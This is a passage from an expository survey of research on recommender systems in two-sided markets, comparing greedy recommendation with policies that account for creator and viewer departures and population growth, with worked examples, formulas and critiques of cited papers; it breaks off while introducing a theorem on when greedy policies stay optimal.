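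Their argument seems incomplete, because it appeals to the case where all thresholds are zero, in which nobody leaves and the greedy policy is optimal. The conclusion is still correct, because a classic NP-complete problem can be turned into the matching problem. That problem is to decide, given a collection of three-element groups, whether some of them cover every element exactly once. Each element becomes a user, and each group becomes a provider who needs three viewers and gives a reward of 1 to its own three members and 0 to everyone else. All users can get a reward of 1 only if the surviving providers form an exact cover, so a fast algorithm for the matching problem would also solve the covering problem.

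Mladenov and colleagues also give an approximation guarantee. An efficient algorithm can find a solution with at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of the maximum welfare. The proof relies on diminishing returns. If $g(S)$ is the best welfare with provider set $S$, then adding provider $c$ helps less when another provider $c'$ is already there:

$$g(S\cup\{c,c'\})-g(S\cup\{c'\})\le g(S\cup\{c\})-g(S).$$

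Earlier work concludes that adding providers one at a time, always taking the most useful one, is good enough. Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures*, point out that this conclusion also requires that adding a provider never lowers welfare. Adding one can lower welfare, because the platform has to divert viewers to each provider it keeps. If four viewers get 2 each from A and nothing from B, and B needs two viewers to stay, then adding B lowers welfare from 8 to 4. A more complicated algorithm still guarantees a fraction $1/e-\delta$ of the maximum welfare, for any small $\delta>0$.

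The 37% guarantee is weak. In the six-viewer example, a total of 3.7 would satisfy it, less than half the greedy policy's total. Mladenov and colleagues instead used a faster method that has no such guarantee, and it did better than the greedy policy in their simulations.

### A small gain and a larger individual loss

In the first example, two viewers give up $2\varepsilon$ each so that a third can gain 2. Mladenov and colleagues constructed a second example that is much less favourable to the subsidy. It has twelve viewers and two providers: A needs two viewers to stay, and B needs ten. The greedy policy sends three viewers to A and nine to B, so B falls one short and leaves. The nine viewers then get nothing, and welfare settles at $5+4\varepsilon$.

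Moving viewer 3 from A to B would keep B on the platform. Each of the nine viewers gains $\varepsilon$, viewer 3 loses $8\varepsilon$, and welfare rises by only $\varepsilon$, to $5+5\varepsilon$. The largest loss any user suffers compared with their ideal policy rises from $\varepsilon$ to $8\varepsilon$.

A platform that objects to concentrating the loss on one person can subtract $\lambda$ times the largest individual loss from the objective. In this example, the greedy outcome then scores best when $\lambda$ exceeds 1/7. The model does not determine $\lambda$, so the platform has to choose it according to how strongly it objects.

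### When users leave as well

Huttenlocher and colleagues kept the threshold for providers and added one for users. Users' tastes and providers' content are vectors, and a user's engagement with a provider is the similarity between their vectors, from 0 to 1. In every period, the platform shows each user $K$ providers. Users leave for good if their engagement with any of these providers falls below a minimum, or if fewer than $K$ providers remain. The platform knows all the vectors and thresholds. Long-run welfare is total engagement per period, again averaged over an infinite horizon.

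In this model the greedy policy can lose everybody. Suppose there are three providers: one makes sports clips, one makes cooking clips and one makes clips that mix the two. Each provider needs four viewers. Of the six viewers, two want sports and cannot stand cooking, and two want cooking and cannot stand sports. The other two tolerate everything, but one prefers sports and the other prefers cooking. All six like the mixed clips well enough to stay. Each viewer sees two providers per period.

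The greedy policy shows all six viewers the mixed clips and either sports or cooking clips. The sports and cooking providers each get three viewers, one fewer than they need, so they leave. The platform then has only one provider and cannot show anyone two, so all six viewers leave. It could have kept everyone by showing the two flexible viewers sports and cooking clips instead of the mixed ones, which would have given each provider four viewers.

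Huttenlocher and colleagues used larger versions of this example to prove that the greedy policy's long-run engagement can be zero on a platform of any size, even when another policy would keep every user and provider. The sudden collapse depends on users who insist on a fixed number of providers. In another of their examples, the platform loses users and providers one at a time until only two of each remain, however many it started with.

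These results are worst cases, so the paper also studies randomly drawn tastes. With ten providers and six recommendations per user, the greedy policy's expected share of the best possible engagement is at most about 3% as the number of users grows. That figure assumes that each user sees more than half of all providers in every period, and that the platform has exactly as many recommendations to give as the providers need in total. Neither assumption is realistic for a large catalogue.

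Huttenlocher and colleagues cite Qian and Xie's study of the streaming site Twitch as evidence that departures spread. When a star left, other people made and watched less of the same kind of content. But a star's exit is quite different from that of a niche creator whom the system neglected.

The computation is also harder when both users and providers can leave. Huttenlocher and colleagues proved that finding a solution within any constant factor of the best is NP-hard. Their proof turns a network into a platform, with a provider for every node and a user for every link. Each user likes only the two providers at the ends of their link, and each provider needs the users on all of its links, so two neighbouring providers cannot both survive. Finding the best platform then means finding the largest set of nodes with no links between them, which is hard even to approximate.

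An efficient algorithm exists if every user has enough like-minded users and suitable providers nearby. In three dimensions, it guarantees at least m/27 of the optimum, where m is the users' minimum engagement level. If m is 0.5, the guarantee is less than 2% of the optimum.

The greedy policy is optimal in this model if only users can leave. Providers then stay whatever the platform recommends, so the problem splits into a separate one for each user. A user's $K$ favourites give that user the most engagement, so if they don't meet the minimum, no other selection will.

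This seems to contradict the earlier example in which a cliffhanger got more watch time than a recipe but made the viewer less likely to return. However, Huttenlocher and colleagues use one quantity for both reward and retention. If the two can diverge, the greedy policy may fail even when only users can leave.

### Users who stay as long as they click

*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies a setting where the short-term proxy and long-run welfare can diverge. Users arrive one after another, and the system recommends item categories to each of them until they leave. A click earns a reward of 1, and the user stays for another round. If the user doesn't click, they leave with a probability that depends on the category. Providers never leave, and long-run welfare is the total number of clicks.

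Suppose first that all users are alike. Category $a$ has click probability $P_a$ and departure probability $\Lambda_a$ after a non-click. The situation is the same in every round for as long as the user stays, so one category is best throughout. If the system always recommends $a$, the expected number of clicks $V_a$ satisfies

$$V_a=P_a+\big(1-\Lambda_a(1-P_a)\big)V_a,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V_a=\frac{P_a}{\Lambda_a(1-P_a)}.$$

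For example, if users click on celebrity gossip with probability 0.6 and leave with probability 0.5 when they don't, gossip brings 0.6/(0.5 × 0.4) = 3 clicks on average. If they click on local news with probability 0.5 and leave with probability 0.2 when they don't, local news brings 0.5/(0.2 × 0.5) = 5. The greedy policy chooses gossip because users are more likely to click on it. This policy would be optimal if both categories had the same departure probability, because the expected number of clicks would then increase with $P_a$.

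The analysis is harder with two types of user whom the system cannot tell apart in advance. Ben-Porat and colleagues solved the case of two categories in which every user leaves the first time they don't click. If one category is at least as good as the other for both types, the greedy policy is optimal. If each type has its own favourite, and each category gets more clicks from the type that favours it than from the other type, the best policy always recommends the same category, though not always the one the greedy policy would choose.

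Suppose a quarter of users are sports fans, who click on sports with probability 0.8 and on cooking with probability 0.1. The rest are home cooks, who click on cooking with probability 0.5 and on sports with probability 0.1. Users leave the first time they don't click. For a new user, cooking has a 0.4 chance of a click and sports has 0.275, so the greedy policy starts with cooking. Each click on cooking makes it more likely that the user is a cook, so the policy always recommends cooking and averages 0.78 clicks per user. Always recommending sports averages 1.08, because sports fans who are shown sports stay longer than cooks who are shown cooking.

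The better policy in this example leaves most users worse off. Home cooks average 0.11 clicks instead of 1, while sports fans average 4 instead of 0.11. A policy that looks ahead doesn't necessarily protect the people whom the greedy policy would drive away, and it may drive away a larger group.

In the remaining case, the types have different favourites but one type clicks more than the other on both categories, and the best policy may switch between categories. In an example from the paper, the first type makes up 40% of users and clicks on categories 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, while the second type clicks on them with probabilities 0.28 and 0.39. The best policy starts with category 2 and switches to category 1 at the seventh recommendation, because users who stay that long are more likely to be of the first type. A greedy policy that updates its estimate of the user's type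 after each click would switch only at the 21st recommendation, because it doesn't account for the first type continuing to click for longer.

Ben-Porat and colleagues use this example to show that any policy that always recommends a single category has regret proportional to the number of users. But always recommending category 2 loses only about 0.00002 of 0.65 clicks per user. Fewer than one user in 200 stays for the seventh recommendation.

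The system can also learn these policies from experience. Ben-Porat and colleagues give an algorithm for two settings, one with identical users and one with two user types and two categories. Its regret over $T$ users grows like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The learning problem remained open with more categories, or with two types who sometimes stay after not clicking.

### Groups that shrink when a shared model serves them badly

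Everyone in these models has a separate match with a provider. Some systems instead use one set of parameters for everybody, and then groups of users compete over how the system sets them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied this with speech recognisers and similar tools in mind. In every round, developers retrain the model to minimise the average error over its current users. If $\lambda_k$ is the expected number of users in group $k$, then

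$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k^{(t)}\big)+b_k .$$

Here $R_k$ is the group's average error, $\nu$ is the share of users who stay, which falls as the error rises, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. A group with a high error shrinks and then counts for less in the average, so the next model serves it even worse. This training is greedy in that each round's model is the best for the users present in that round.

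In the simplest example from Hashimoto and colleagues, the model outputs one number $\theta$. One group of users wants $-1$ and the other wants $1$, and the error $R$ is the squared distance from what a group wants. The fraction of a group that stays each round is $\nu(R)=e^{-R}$. When the groups are the same size, the best output is 0, both groups have an error of 1, and 37% of users stay. This balanced state is unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger, $\theta$ moves towards it, and the imbalance grows by about 10% per round at first. Eventually the model serves only one group, while the other has an error of 4 and loses 98% of its members every round.

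The greedy approach survives if retention is not too sensitive to errors. In this example, the balanced state is stable if

$$\nu(1)+2\,|\nu'(1)|<1 .$$

Suppose half of the users stay at an error of 1, and one more unit of error drives away another 10% of users. The left-hand side is then 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7, and small imbalances shrink by 30% per round because newcomers join both groups in equal numbers and outweigh them. If error is absolute instead of squared, no retention function makes the balance stable, because the best output jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the groups differ in size.

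Hashimoto and colleagues propose minimising the highest average error across all user populations that are not too different from the current one. This gives more weight to badly served users without requiring developers to know who belongs to which group, though it does require a lower bound on the size of the smallest group.

This result applies only partly to recommendation. If a system can predict accurately for each user separately, improving one group's recommendations does not worsen another's, so the greedy policy does not cause this kind of decline. The result is relevant when groups share a model too simple to fit all of them, or when a small group provides too little data.

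### Can fairness over time raise total utility?

De Pasquale and colleagues argue that guaranteeing exposure to providers can keep useful ones on the platform, so rules that usually appear to sacrifice utility for fairness may not do so over a longer period. A guarantee also reduces utility less if the provider only has to reach its target by the end of the period. If a creator needs 10% of views over a week, and fans make up 5% of Monday's audience but 15% of Saturday's, showing the creator's clips only to fans may be enough. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a simple method for meeting such targets, which raises an item's score in proportion to how far its provider is behind schedule.

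The example has two groups of 100 users and one group of 10, and each user sees one provider. Both large groups get 0.9 from provider 1. The small group gets 0.9 from provider 2 but only 0.2 from provider 1. Provider 3 is almost useless to everyone. Providers tend to leave if they get less than 10% of exposure.

The greedy policy at first earns a total of 189, but provider 2 gets under 5% of exposure and leaves, which lowers the total to 182. To reach 10%, provider 2 needs 11 viewers from the large groups. Viewers in the second group lose the least by moving. They get 0.4 each from provider 2, which is 0.5 less than before. Compared with letting provider 2 leave, moving them gains 7 for the small group and loses 5.5 for the second group, so the total is 183.5 instead of 182.

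This barely supports the argument. A rule that guarantees 10% to *every* provider would also support provider 3 and lower the total to 164.6. De Pasquale and colleagues note this problem and suggest making the guarantee proportional to each provider's relevance to users, which gives provider 3 almost nothing.

The gain also depends on a sharp threshold, but in their example the probability of staying rises smoothly with exposure. At exactly 10% exposure, provider 2 still has a 50% chance of leaving. Giving it 15% cuts that chance to under 1%, but the total drops to about 178, which is worse than losing the provider. The six-viewer example of Mladenov and colleagues is better evidence that a subsidy can raise total utility, although it also has a sharp threshold.

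### Who pays for the subsidy

One objection to subsidising providers is that it gives present users worse matches. In the six-viewer example, viewers 3 and 5 receive a worse match in every period and get nothing in return, because their favourite providers were never at risk. On a real platform, the same person may want football one evening and an obscure recipe another, so subsidies may worsen some of their recommendations and improve others. But the gains are not guaranteed to offset the losses for each user.

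The greedy policy also harms users, since viewer 6 loses 2 per period so that two others each avoid losing $2\varepsilon$. Mladenov and colleagues defend the subsidy on utilitarian grounds, and in this example concern for the worst-off user also supports it. Even in their second example, viewer 3 is still far better off after losing $8\varepsilon$ than the nine people who gain. The objection is stronger if what matters is how much any one person has to give up for others, and the penalty $\lambda$ can account for that.

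Users also lose less if each sees many items and later ones matter less, because the system can replace someone's tenth clip and keep the first. If users can leave, the level of engagement they need to stay limits their loss, though the loss may still be large. In one example from Huttenlocher and colleagues, the best policy reduces a flexible user's engagement from 0.87 to 0.5, the lowest level at which that user would stay.

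A more practical worry is that diverting users from the providers they prefer certainly makes their recommendations worse, while the benefit depends on knowing the thresholds. If provider C needs three viewers instead of two, viewers 3 and 5 get worse recommendations and C leaves anyway. Mladenov and colleagues suggest aiming somewhat above the estimated thresholds for safety, but this diverts even more users.

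## Theory for platforms whose two sides grow together

In the models of departing providers, a platform can only keep or lose what it has, but real platforms also grow. Good cooking clips attract more viewers who cook, and the larger audience encourages more people to make cooking clips. Kiyohara and colleagues built a model of this growth, in which groups that shrink can also recover. The greedy policy can fail in this model even when nobody is about to leave, because it ignores how large each group could become.

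### From recommendations to populations

The model sorts viewers into $K$ groups and providers into $L$ groups, for example by interest and by genre. Viewer group $k$ has population $\lambda_k$ and provider group $l$ has population $\lambda_l$. A group can also be a single person, whose "population" is then the time they spend watching or the amount they produce. The policy shows provider group $l$ to viewer group $k$ with probability $\pi_{k,l}$. Three quantities follow:

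$$q_{k,l}=b_{k,l}+f_{k,l}(\lambda_l),\qquad s_k=\sum_l \pi_{k,l}\,q_{k,l},\qquad e_l=\sum_k \pi_{k,l}\,\lambda_k .$$

The utility $q_{k,l}$ that viewers in group $k$ get from provider group $l$ is a base match $b_{k,l}$ plus a *population effect* $f_{k,l}$. The population effect rises with the number of providers, partly because an app can usually find a better cooking clip among a thousand than among ten. Satisfaction $s_k$ is the average utility of what group $k$ sees, and exposure $e_l$ is the number of viewers that provider group $l$ reaches.

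Each population then moves part of the way towards a *reference population*, written $\bar\lambda$:

$$\lambda_{t+1,k}-\lambda_{t,k}=\eta_k\big[\bar\lambda_k(s_{t,k})-\lambda_{t,k}\big],\qquad \lambda_{t+1,l}-\lambda_{t,l}=\eta_l\big[\bar\lambda_l(e_{t,l})-\lambda_{t,l}\big].$$

The reference population is the size a group would eventually reach if its satisfaction or exposure stayed at the current level. The parameter $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between the current and reference populations that closes each period. If an app has 60 cooks with a reference population of 80, and $\eta=0.1$, it will have 62 cooks in the next period.

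Kiyohara and colleagues justify the reference population by assuming that people weigh the cost of taking part against the benefit. If the cost differs from person to person, the reference population is the number of people whose cost is below the current benefit. When most people's costs are close to a typical value, this number follows an S-curve as satisfaction rises. Few people join at low satisfaction, many join over a narrow range in the middle, and then hardly anyone is left to join.

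Welfare in each period is population times satisfaction, summed over the viewer groups:

$$R(\pi;\lambda)=\sum_k \lambda_k s_k .$$

As in the model of Mladenov and colleagues, welfare excludes the providers' own benefit. If a group's reference population is proportional to its satisfaction, its welfare in equilibrium is proportional to the square of its satisfaction. Raising a group's satisfaction from 4 to 5 then adds three times as much welfare as raising an equally responsive group's from 1 to 2. The measure therefore gives more weight to improvements for groups that are already well served, because more satisfied groups are also larger.

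### A platform with a tipping point

The simplest case has one viewer group and one provider group, so the platform has no choice about what to recommend. Kiyohara and colleagues use it to show that the same platform can have several equilibria. Let $v$ be the number of viewers and $c$ the number of creators, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with reference populations

$$\bar v(c)=\sigma\big(4(2c-1)\big),\qquad \bar c(v)=\sigma\big(3(2v-1)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

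Both curves are S-shaped. There are three equilibria, the points where each population equals its reference level. The table also gives the product of the two curves' slopes and the welfare, assuming satisfaction equals $c$.

| Viewers | Creators | Welfare | Product of slopes | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.002 | 0.07 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | No |
| 0.972 | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.07 | Yes |

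The product of the slopes determines stability. Suppose both sides adjust at the same speed $\eta$, and let $m_v$ and $m_c$ be the slopes of $\bar v$ and $\bar c$ at an equilibrium. A small deviation then evolves as

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta v_{t+1}\\ \Delta c_{t+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1-\eta & \eta\, m_v\\ \eta\, m_c & 1-\eta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\Delta v_t\\ \Delta c_t\end{pmatrix}.$$

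The larger eigenvalue of this matrix is $1-\eta+\eta\sqrt{m_v m_c}$, which exceeds 1 exactly when $m_v m_c>1$. At the midpoint the slopes are 2 and 1.5, so their product is 3. With $\eta=0.1$, a deviation along the corresponding eigenvector grows by about 7% per period at the midpoint and shrinks by about 7% per period at either outer point.

The midpoint is therefore a tipping point, which economists call critical mass. A platform fills up if both sides start slightly above it and empties if both start slightly below. If one side starts above and the other below, a platform near the midpoint grows when $(v-0.5)+1.15\,(c-0.5)$ is positive and declines when it is negative, as long as adjustment is slow. An app with viewers at 0.6 and creators at 0.4 declines, while one with viewers at 0.4 and creators at 0.6 grows.

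If the populations adjust too fast, the platform may never settle. With $\eta=1$, an app that starts with 0.972 viewers and 0.056 creators has 0.028 viewers and 0.945 creators in the next period, then returns to its starting point and repeats the cycle forever. Kiyohara and colleagues therefore claim convergence only for small enough $\eta$. They also state that an equilibrium always exists if the curves are continuous with bounded slopes, which is slightly too broad. For example, with $\bar v=2c+1$ and $\bar c=2v+1$, both populations grow without limit. An upper bound on the reference populations rules this out, and any real platform has one.

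If both curves are concave instead of S-shaped, so that each extra creator or viewer has a smaller effect than the last, a single pair of groups cannot have a tipping point between two stable states. This is because the combined response of viewers to viewers, $\bar v(\bar c(v))$, is then also concave, and a concave curve can cross the line of equality from above only once. With several provider groups, a greedy policy can create a tipping point even if every curve is concave. If two groups are equally good, the policy sends all viewers to whichever is slightly larger, and the other group shrinks.

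### Does equal exposure prevent polarisation?

Kiyohara and colleagues argue that concentrated exposure allows equilibria with winners and losers, while a fair distribution of exposure rules them out. The preprint bases this on a condition for stability that seems to be wrong. For one viewer group and one provider group, it reduces to

$$\eta_c(1-\eta_c)\,\eta_v\,m_v m_c<1 .$$

At the midpoint of the previous example, the left-hand side is at most $0.25\times1\times3=0.75$, so the unstable midpoint satisfies the condition for every speed of adjustment. The mistake appears to be in how the proof finds the eigenvalues. It splits the matrix into blocks and writes its determinant as a product of two smaller determinants. This is valid, but the eigenvalues of the smaller matrices are generally not those of the whole matrix.

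Even with a correct condition, the argument would have a gap, because the condition is only sufficient for stability. An equilibrium that violates it may still be stable, so a policy cannot rule out an equilibrium just by violating the condition. Kiyohara and colleagues nevertheless repeat the conclusion about concentrated exposure in their slides for the published conference paper, where it again appears next to a sufficient condition.

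A narrower version of the claim follows directly from the definition of exposure. If the policy shows every provider group to every viewer equally often, each provider group gets exposure

$$e_l=\frac{1}{L}\sum_k\lambda_k .$$

Provider groups that respond to exposure in the same way must then have the same population in any equilibrium, so one cannot thrive while another disappears. But they can all be small. The platform in the table has only one provider group, so exposure is always equal, yet its nearly empty state is stable. Groups that need different amounts of exposure can also end up with very different populations.

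Polarisation is not always bad for viewers either. If everybody has the same tastes, splitting the audience between two equally good provider groups leaves both groups smaller and makes the clips worse than if one group had the whole audience. Equal exposure is more likely to help if tastes differ and each group needs only a moderate audience to reach full quality.

### Policy regret and population regret

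To measure what a policy loses, Kiyohara and colleagues compare it with the best fixed policy $\pi^*$, the one that earns the most over the whole period if the platform never changes it. Let $\lambda_t^*$ be the populations under $\pi^*$ and $\lambda_t$ those under the policy $\pi_t$ that the platform actually uses. Let $G(\lambda)$ be the highest welfare available in one period with populations $\lambda$, which the platform gets by showing every viewer group its current favourite:

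$$G(\lambda)=\sum_k\lambda_k\max_l\big(b_{k,l}+f_{k,l}(\lambda_l)\big).$$

Adding and subtracting $G(\lambda_t^*)$ and $G(\lambda_t)$ splits the regret in each period:

$$R(\pi^*;\lambda_t^*)-R(\pi_t;\lambda_t)=\underbrace{G(\lambda_t^*)-G(\lambda_t)}_{\text{population regret}}+\underbrace{G(\lambda_t)-R(\pi_t;\lambda_t)}_{\text{policy regret}}-\underbrace{\big[G(\lambda_t^*)-R(\pi^*;\lambda_t^*)\big]}_{\text{short-term price}} .$$

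*Policy regret* is the loss from not giving today's viewers their favourites. *Population regret* is the loss from having worse populations than the best fixed policy would have built up. The last term is the loss from the best fixed policy not giving all of its own viewers their favourites. Kiyohara and colleagues treat this term as a constant because it doesn't depend on which policy the platform uses. It has the wrong sign in the preprint.

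For example, suppose an app has a fixed group of 100 sports fans and a group of cooks whose size can change. Fans get 5 units of satisfaction from a sports clip and 4 from a cooking clip. Cooks get nothing from a sports clip. From a cooking clip they get 1.5, plus 0.25 for each cooking creator, up to ten creators. The reference population of cooks is 20 times their satisfaction, and the reference number of cooking creators is a tenth of the creators' exposure. Once the populations have settled, the two policies compare as follows.

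| | Greedy policy | Best fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cooking clips shown to fans | 0% | 20% |
| Cooks | 60 | 80 |
| Cooking creators | 6 | 10 |
| Fans' welfare | 500 | 480 |
| Cooks' welfare | 180 | 320 |
| Total welfare | 680 | 800 |
| Highest one-period welfare with these populations | 680 | 820 |

The greedy policy has a population regret of 820 − 680 = 140 and no policy regret. The best fixed policy reaches 800, which is 20 short of 820, so the total regret of the greedy policy is 140 − 20 = 120 per period.

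The greedy policy has zero policy regret by definition. It can't change population regret in the current period, because current populations result from earlier recommendations. It could reduce population regret in later periods, but its objective doesn't count that reduction. The greedy policy is still optimal if no other policy can reduce population regret by more than it adds in policy regret. The next section covers when this holds.

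A policy that ignores tastes can have both high population regret and high policy regret. If the app shows everybody half sports and half cooking, viewers who prefer cooking spend half their time on clips they don't want, and their number falls to about 31. Total welfare is 499.4, population regret is 221.2, and policy regret is 99.4. Subtracting the price of 20 from the sum of the two regrets leaves 300.6, more than twice the regret of the greedy policy.

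Switching from the greedy policy to the best fixed one also takes time to raise welfare. With $\eta=0.5$, welfare first drops from 680 to 660, because fans see clips they like less before the number of creators changes. It rises to 675 in the second period and passes its original level only in the third, at 691, so a platform that judged the switch by its first two periods would reverse it.

### The look-ahead policy

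Kiyohara and colleagues propose a *look-ahead policy* to reduce population regret. In each period, the platform works out the reference populations $\bar\lambda_t(\pi)$ that each possible policy $\pi$ would produce, given today's populations. It then chooses the policy whose reference populations would allow the highest welfare:

$$\pi_t^{(d)}=\arg\max_\pi\, G\big(\bar\lambda_t(\pi)\big).$$

Suppose the app in the example starts with the 60 cooks and six creators that the greedy policy produces. If it shows fans a share $x$ of cooking clips, cooking creators get exposure $60+100x$, so their reference population is $6+10x$. The reference population of cooks is still 60, because the clips on offer today are no better than before. The score is therefore

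$$500+60\times(3+2.5x)=680+150x$$

until the reference number of creators reaches ten, at $x=0.4$. The app starts by showing fans 40% cooking clips. (Larger shares get the same score here only because the number of fans is fixed. If fans reacted even slightly to lower satisfaction, 40% would be best.) As more cooks arrive, creators need less help from fans, and the share falls to 20%, which is the best fixed policy.

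The score values the reference populations as if every viewer then got their favourite, so it includes the benefit of building up those populations but not what the fans lose in the process. That loss can lower the score only by causing dissatisfied viewers to leave. If fans got 10 from sports and 2 from cooking, the look-ahead policy would make the same choices as before, but total welfare would settle at 1,160, compared with 1,180 under the greedy policy.

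Kiyohara and colleagues allow for this by mixing the look-ahead policy with the greedy policy $\pi_t^{(m)}$:

$$\pi_t=\beta\,\pi_t^{(d)}+(1-\beta)\,\pi_t^{(m)} .$$

The weight $\beta$ is 0 for the pure greedy policy and 1 for the pure look-ahead policy. In the original example, with $\beta=0.5$, fans see about 13% cooking clips and total welfare is about 756, roughly halfway between the greedy outcome and the best one. In the version where fans dislike cooking more, $\beta=0$ is best. The theory gives no way to pick $\beta$ in advance. Kiyohara and colleagues leave it to the platform's preference between short-term and long-term goals. But the two versions of the example show that the right value also depends on the viewers, so a platform that cares only about the long run may still want a low $\beta$.

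With many groups, the platform cannot try every policy. Kiyohara and colleagues replace the choice of each viewer's favourite with a smooth approximation that puts most of the probability on the best provider groups, then improve the policy by gradient ascent. The objective may have several peaks, so this method can stop at one that isn't the highest.

### Why one step ahead is not a full plan

The look-ahead policy predicts future populations by assuming that satisfaction and exposure stay at the levels the chosen policy produces today. But these levels change as soon as the populations do. With more creators, cooking clips improve, which attracts more cooks, whose attention supports more creators. The projection covers only the beginning of this chain. If fans see 20% cooking clips, it predicts eight creators, 60 cooks and a score of 710, but the populations settle at ten creators and 80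 cooks, for a score of 820.

This error did no lasting harm in the example, but it can when there is a tipping point. Suppose the cooks and cooking creators instead follow the S-curves from earlier and are at the nearly empty equilibrium, with 0.028 viewers and 0.056 creators. The app also has plenty of sports fans and can redirect some of their attention to cooking, which adds 0.3 to the cooking creators' exposure. If populations adjust fully in each period, six periods of this subsidy bring cooking to 0.77 viewers and 0.65 creators, past the tipping point. The app can then stop the subsidy, and cooking continues to grow by itself until its welfare reaches 0.918 per period.

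The look-ahead policy would probably never start the subsidy. In its projection, the number of creators rises from 0.056 to 0.26 but the number of cooks stays at 0.028, so the projected gain is only about 0.006. Any larger projected loss from dissatisfied fans would rule out the subsidy, even though the eventual gain is more than a hundred times the projected one. A full planner would compare whole sequences of populations, as in the Bellman equation, and could find that a temporary loss leads to a larger gain later.

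The same example shows that zero regret, measured against the best fixed policy, does not mean that a platform has done as well as it could. A fixed policy that subsidises cooking must keep doing so even after the tipping point, and a fixed policy without the subsidy leaves cooking nearly empty. Over a long enough period, a temporary subsidy therefore beats every fixed policy the app could have chosen, so its regret is negative.

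Planning over many periods is possible in some models of growing platforms. *Optimal Growth of a Two-Sided Platform with Heterogeneous Agents* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a platform that sets commissions over $T$ periods while its populations of buyers and sellers grow. The paper's policy loses at most a constant amount of profit, however large $T$ is, so the average loss per period tends to zero. This guarantee does not carry over to recommendations chosen for viewers' welfare, because the platform steers growth through commissions and aims for profit. Kiyohara and colleagues support their policy with simulations instead (see the section on simulations).

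### Learning the curves from data

So far, the platform has known the population effects and the reference curves. If it doesn't, Kiyohara and colleagues suggest a burn-in period during which it mostly follows the greedy policy but sometimes recommends at random. It records satisfaction, exposure, utilities and populations, and then fits curves to these data. Nobody can observe a reference population directly, but rearranging the update rule gives

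$$\bar\lambda_t=\lambda_t+\frac{\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda_t}{\eta}.$$

If the number of cooks rises from 60 to 62 and $\eta=0.1$, the reference population must be 80. After the burn-in, the platform uses the fitted curves in the look-ahead policy and keeps updating them as new data arrive.

The platform must know $\eta$ to use the formula, and slow adjustment magnifies errors in the user count. With $\eta=0.1$, counting 63 users instead of 62 would raise the estimate from 80 to 90. Seasonal changes and advertising campaigns also affect the number of users, and a platform using the formula would attribute their effects to the recommendations.

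A short burn-in may also reveal too little about the curves. If the app in the example has six cooking creators and hardly ever shows cooking clips to fans, it gets almost no data on how good those clips would be with ten creators, so it has to rely on the assumed shape of the curve. In one of their simulations, Kiyohara and colleagues fit an exponential curve that flattens out as it rises. This is reasonable for a concave effect, but it can't represent an S-curve, so it would miss the kind of tipping point in their own one-group example. A platform could look for such a point by giving a few small genres much more exposure for a while, though this would make recommendations worse for the viewers involved.

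### Other models with feedback between the two sides

The idea that the two sides of a market drive each other's growth predates this application to recommendation. In *Dynamics of Two-Sided Markets*, for instance, Rayskin (2016) derived the long-run size of both sides from general properties of the functions that describe how each side attracts the other. Kiyohara and colleagues add a policy that matches viewers with providers.

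More recent work suggests that dependence on the starting point is not peculiar to their equations. Zhu, Cheung and Xie (2025), in *Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets*, model creators who compete for a fixed total amount of attention. Each creator $j$ chooses a quality $q_j$, which is costly to raise, and the platform chooses a visibility $v_j$. In one version of the model, each creator has a weight $w_j$ that depends on the current share of attention $\phi_j$, and the next share is this weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

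$$w_j=q_j\,v_j\,\phi_j^{\,r},\qquad \phi_j^{\text{next}}=\frac{w_j}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The parameter $r$ measures how strongly users follow what is already popular. If quality and visibility never change and $r$ is below 1, the shares always settle at the same values, proportional to $(q_jv_j)^{1/(1-r)}$. Popularity magnifies differences in quality and visibility without creating a tipping point. For two equally visible clips with qualities 0.6 and 0.5, the better clip gets 55% of attention at $r=0$ and 86% at $r=0.9$.

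The result changes when creators adjust their quality in response to their share. Zhu and colleagues show that the system then moves as if downhill on a landscape that can have several valleys, and the starting point determines which one it reaches. In their illustration with three items, the same starting points lead to a single outcome when $r = 0.1$, to several outcomes when $r = 0.38$, and towards the edge of the landscape, where an item has no attention left, when $r = 0.5$. The platform's ranking rule also changes the shape of the landscape.

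This supports the view that feedback between the two sides can create tipping points, and that recommendations can affect which outcome a platform reaches. However, the model does not cover growth, because total attention is fixed and one creator's gain is always another's loss. It also assumes that each item has the same quality for everyone, which leaves out the differences in taste that make a niche worth supporting.

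Content quality, like quantity, can change sharply at a threshold. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) finds thresholds that separate a collapse into low quality from outcomes where high and low quality coexist. Quality usually collapses when people with limited attention can't tell good content from bad well enough. In the model of Kiyohara and colleagues, by contrast, more providers always mean better content, so growth can never fill the platform with content that nobody wants.

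Users can also leave a platform because it served them well, as when they find a partner on a matching platform. Ikegami (2026) studies such platforms in *Exposure Design for Two-Sided Platforms*. Maximising the immediate gain from matches pairs off the most promising people early, which leaves fewer options for everyone still searching. The greedy policy fails for a different reason on the video app, where viewers stay because they like what they see and the danger is neglecting groups that could grow. A model in which satisfaction always increases the population would get the direction of the effect wrong for a matching platform.

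## When greedy stays optimal as populations change

The greedy policy can still be optimal when both sides of a platform respond to recommendations, but the known conditions for this are narrow. The main result, Theorem 3 of Kiyohara and colleagues, assumes that every response in their model is linear. The population effect is $a_0$ times the number of providers in a group, the reference number of viewers is $a_1$ times their satisfaction, and the reference number of providers is $a_2$ times their exposure. The slopes must be the same for all provider groups.

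The theorem concerns policies that mix greedy and random recommendation:

$$\pi^{(\epsilon)}_{k,l}=(1-\epsilon)\,\mathbf 1\{l=\arg\max_{l'} b_{k,l'}\}+\frac{\epsilon}{L}.$$

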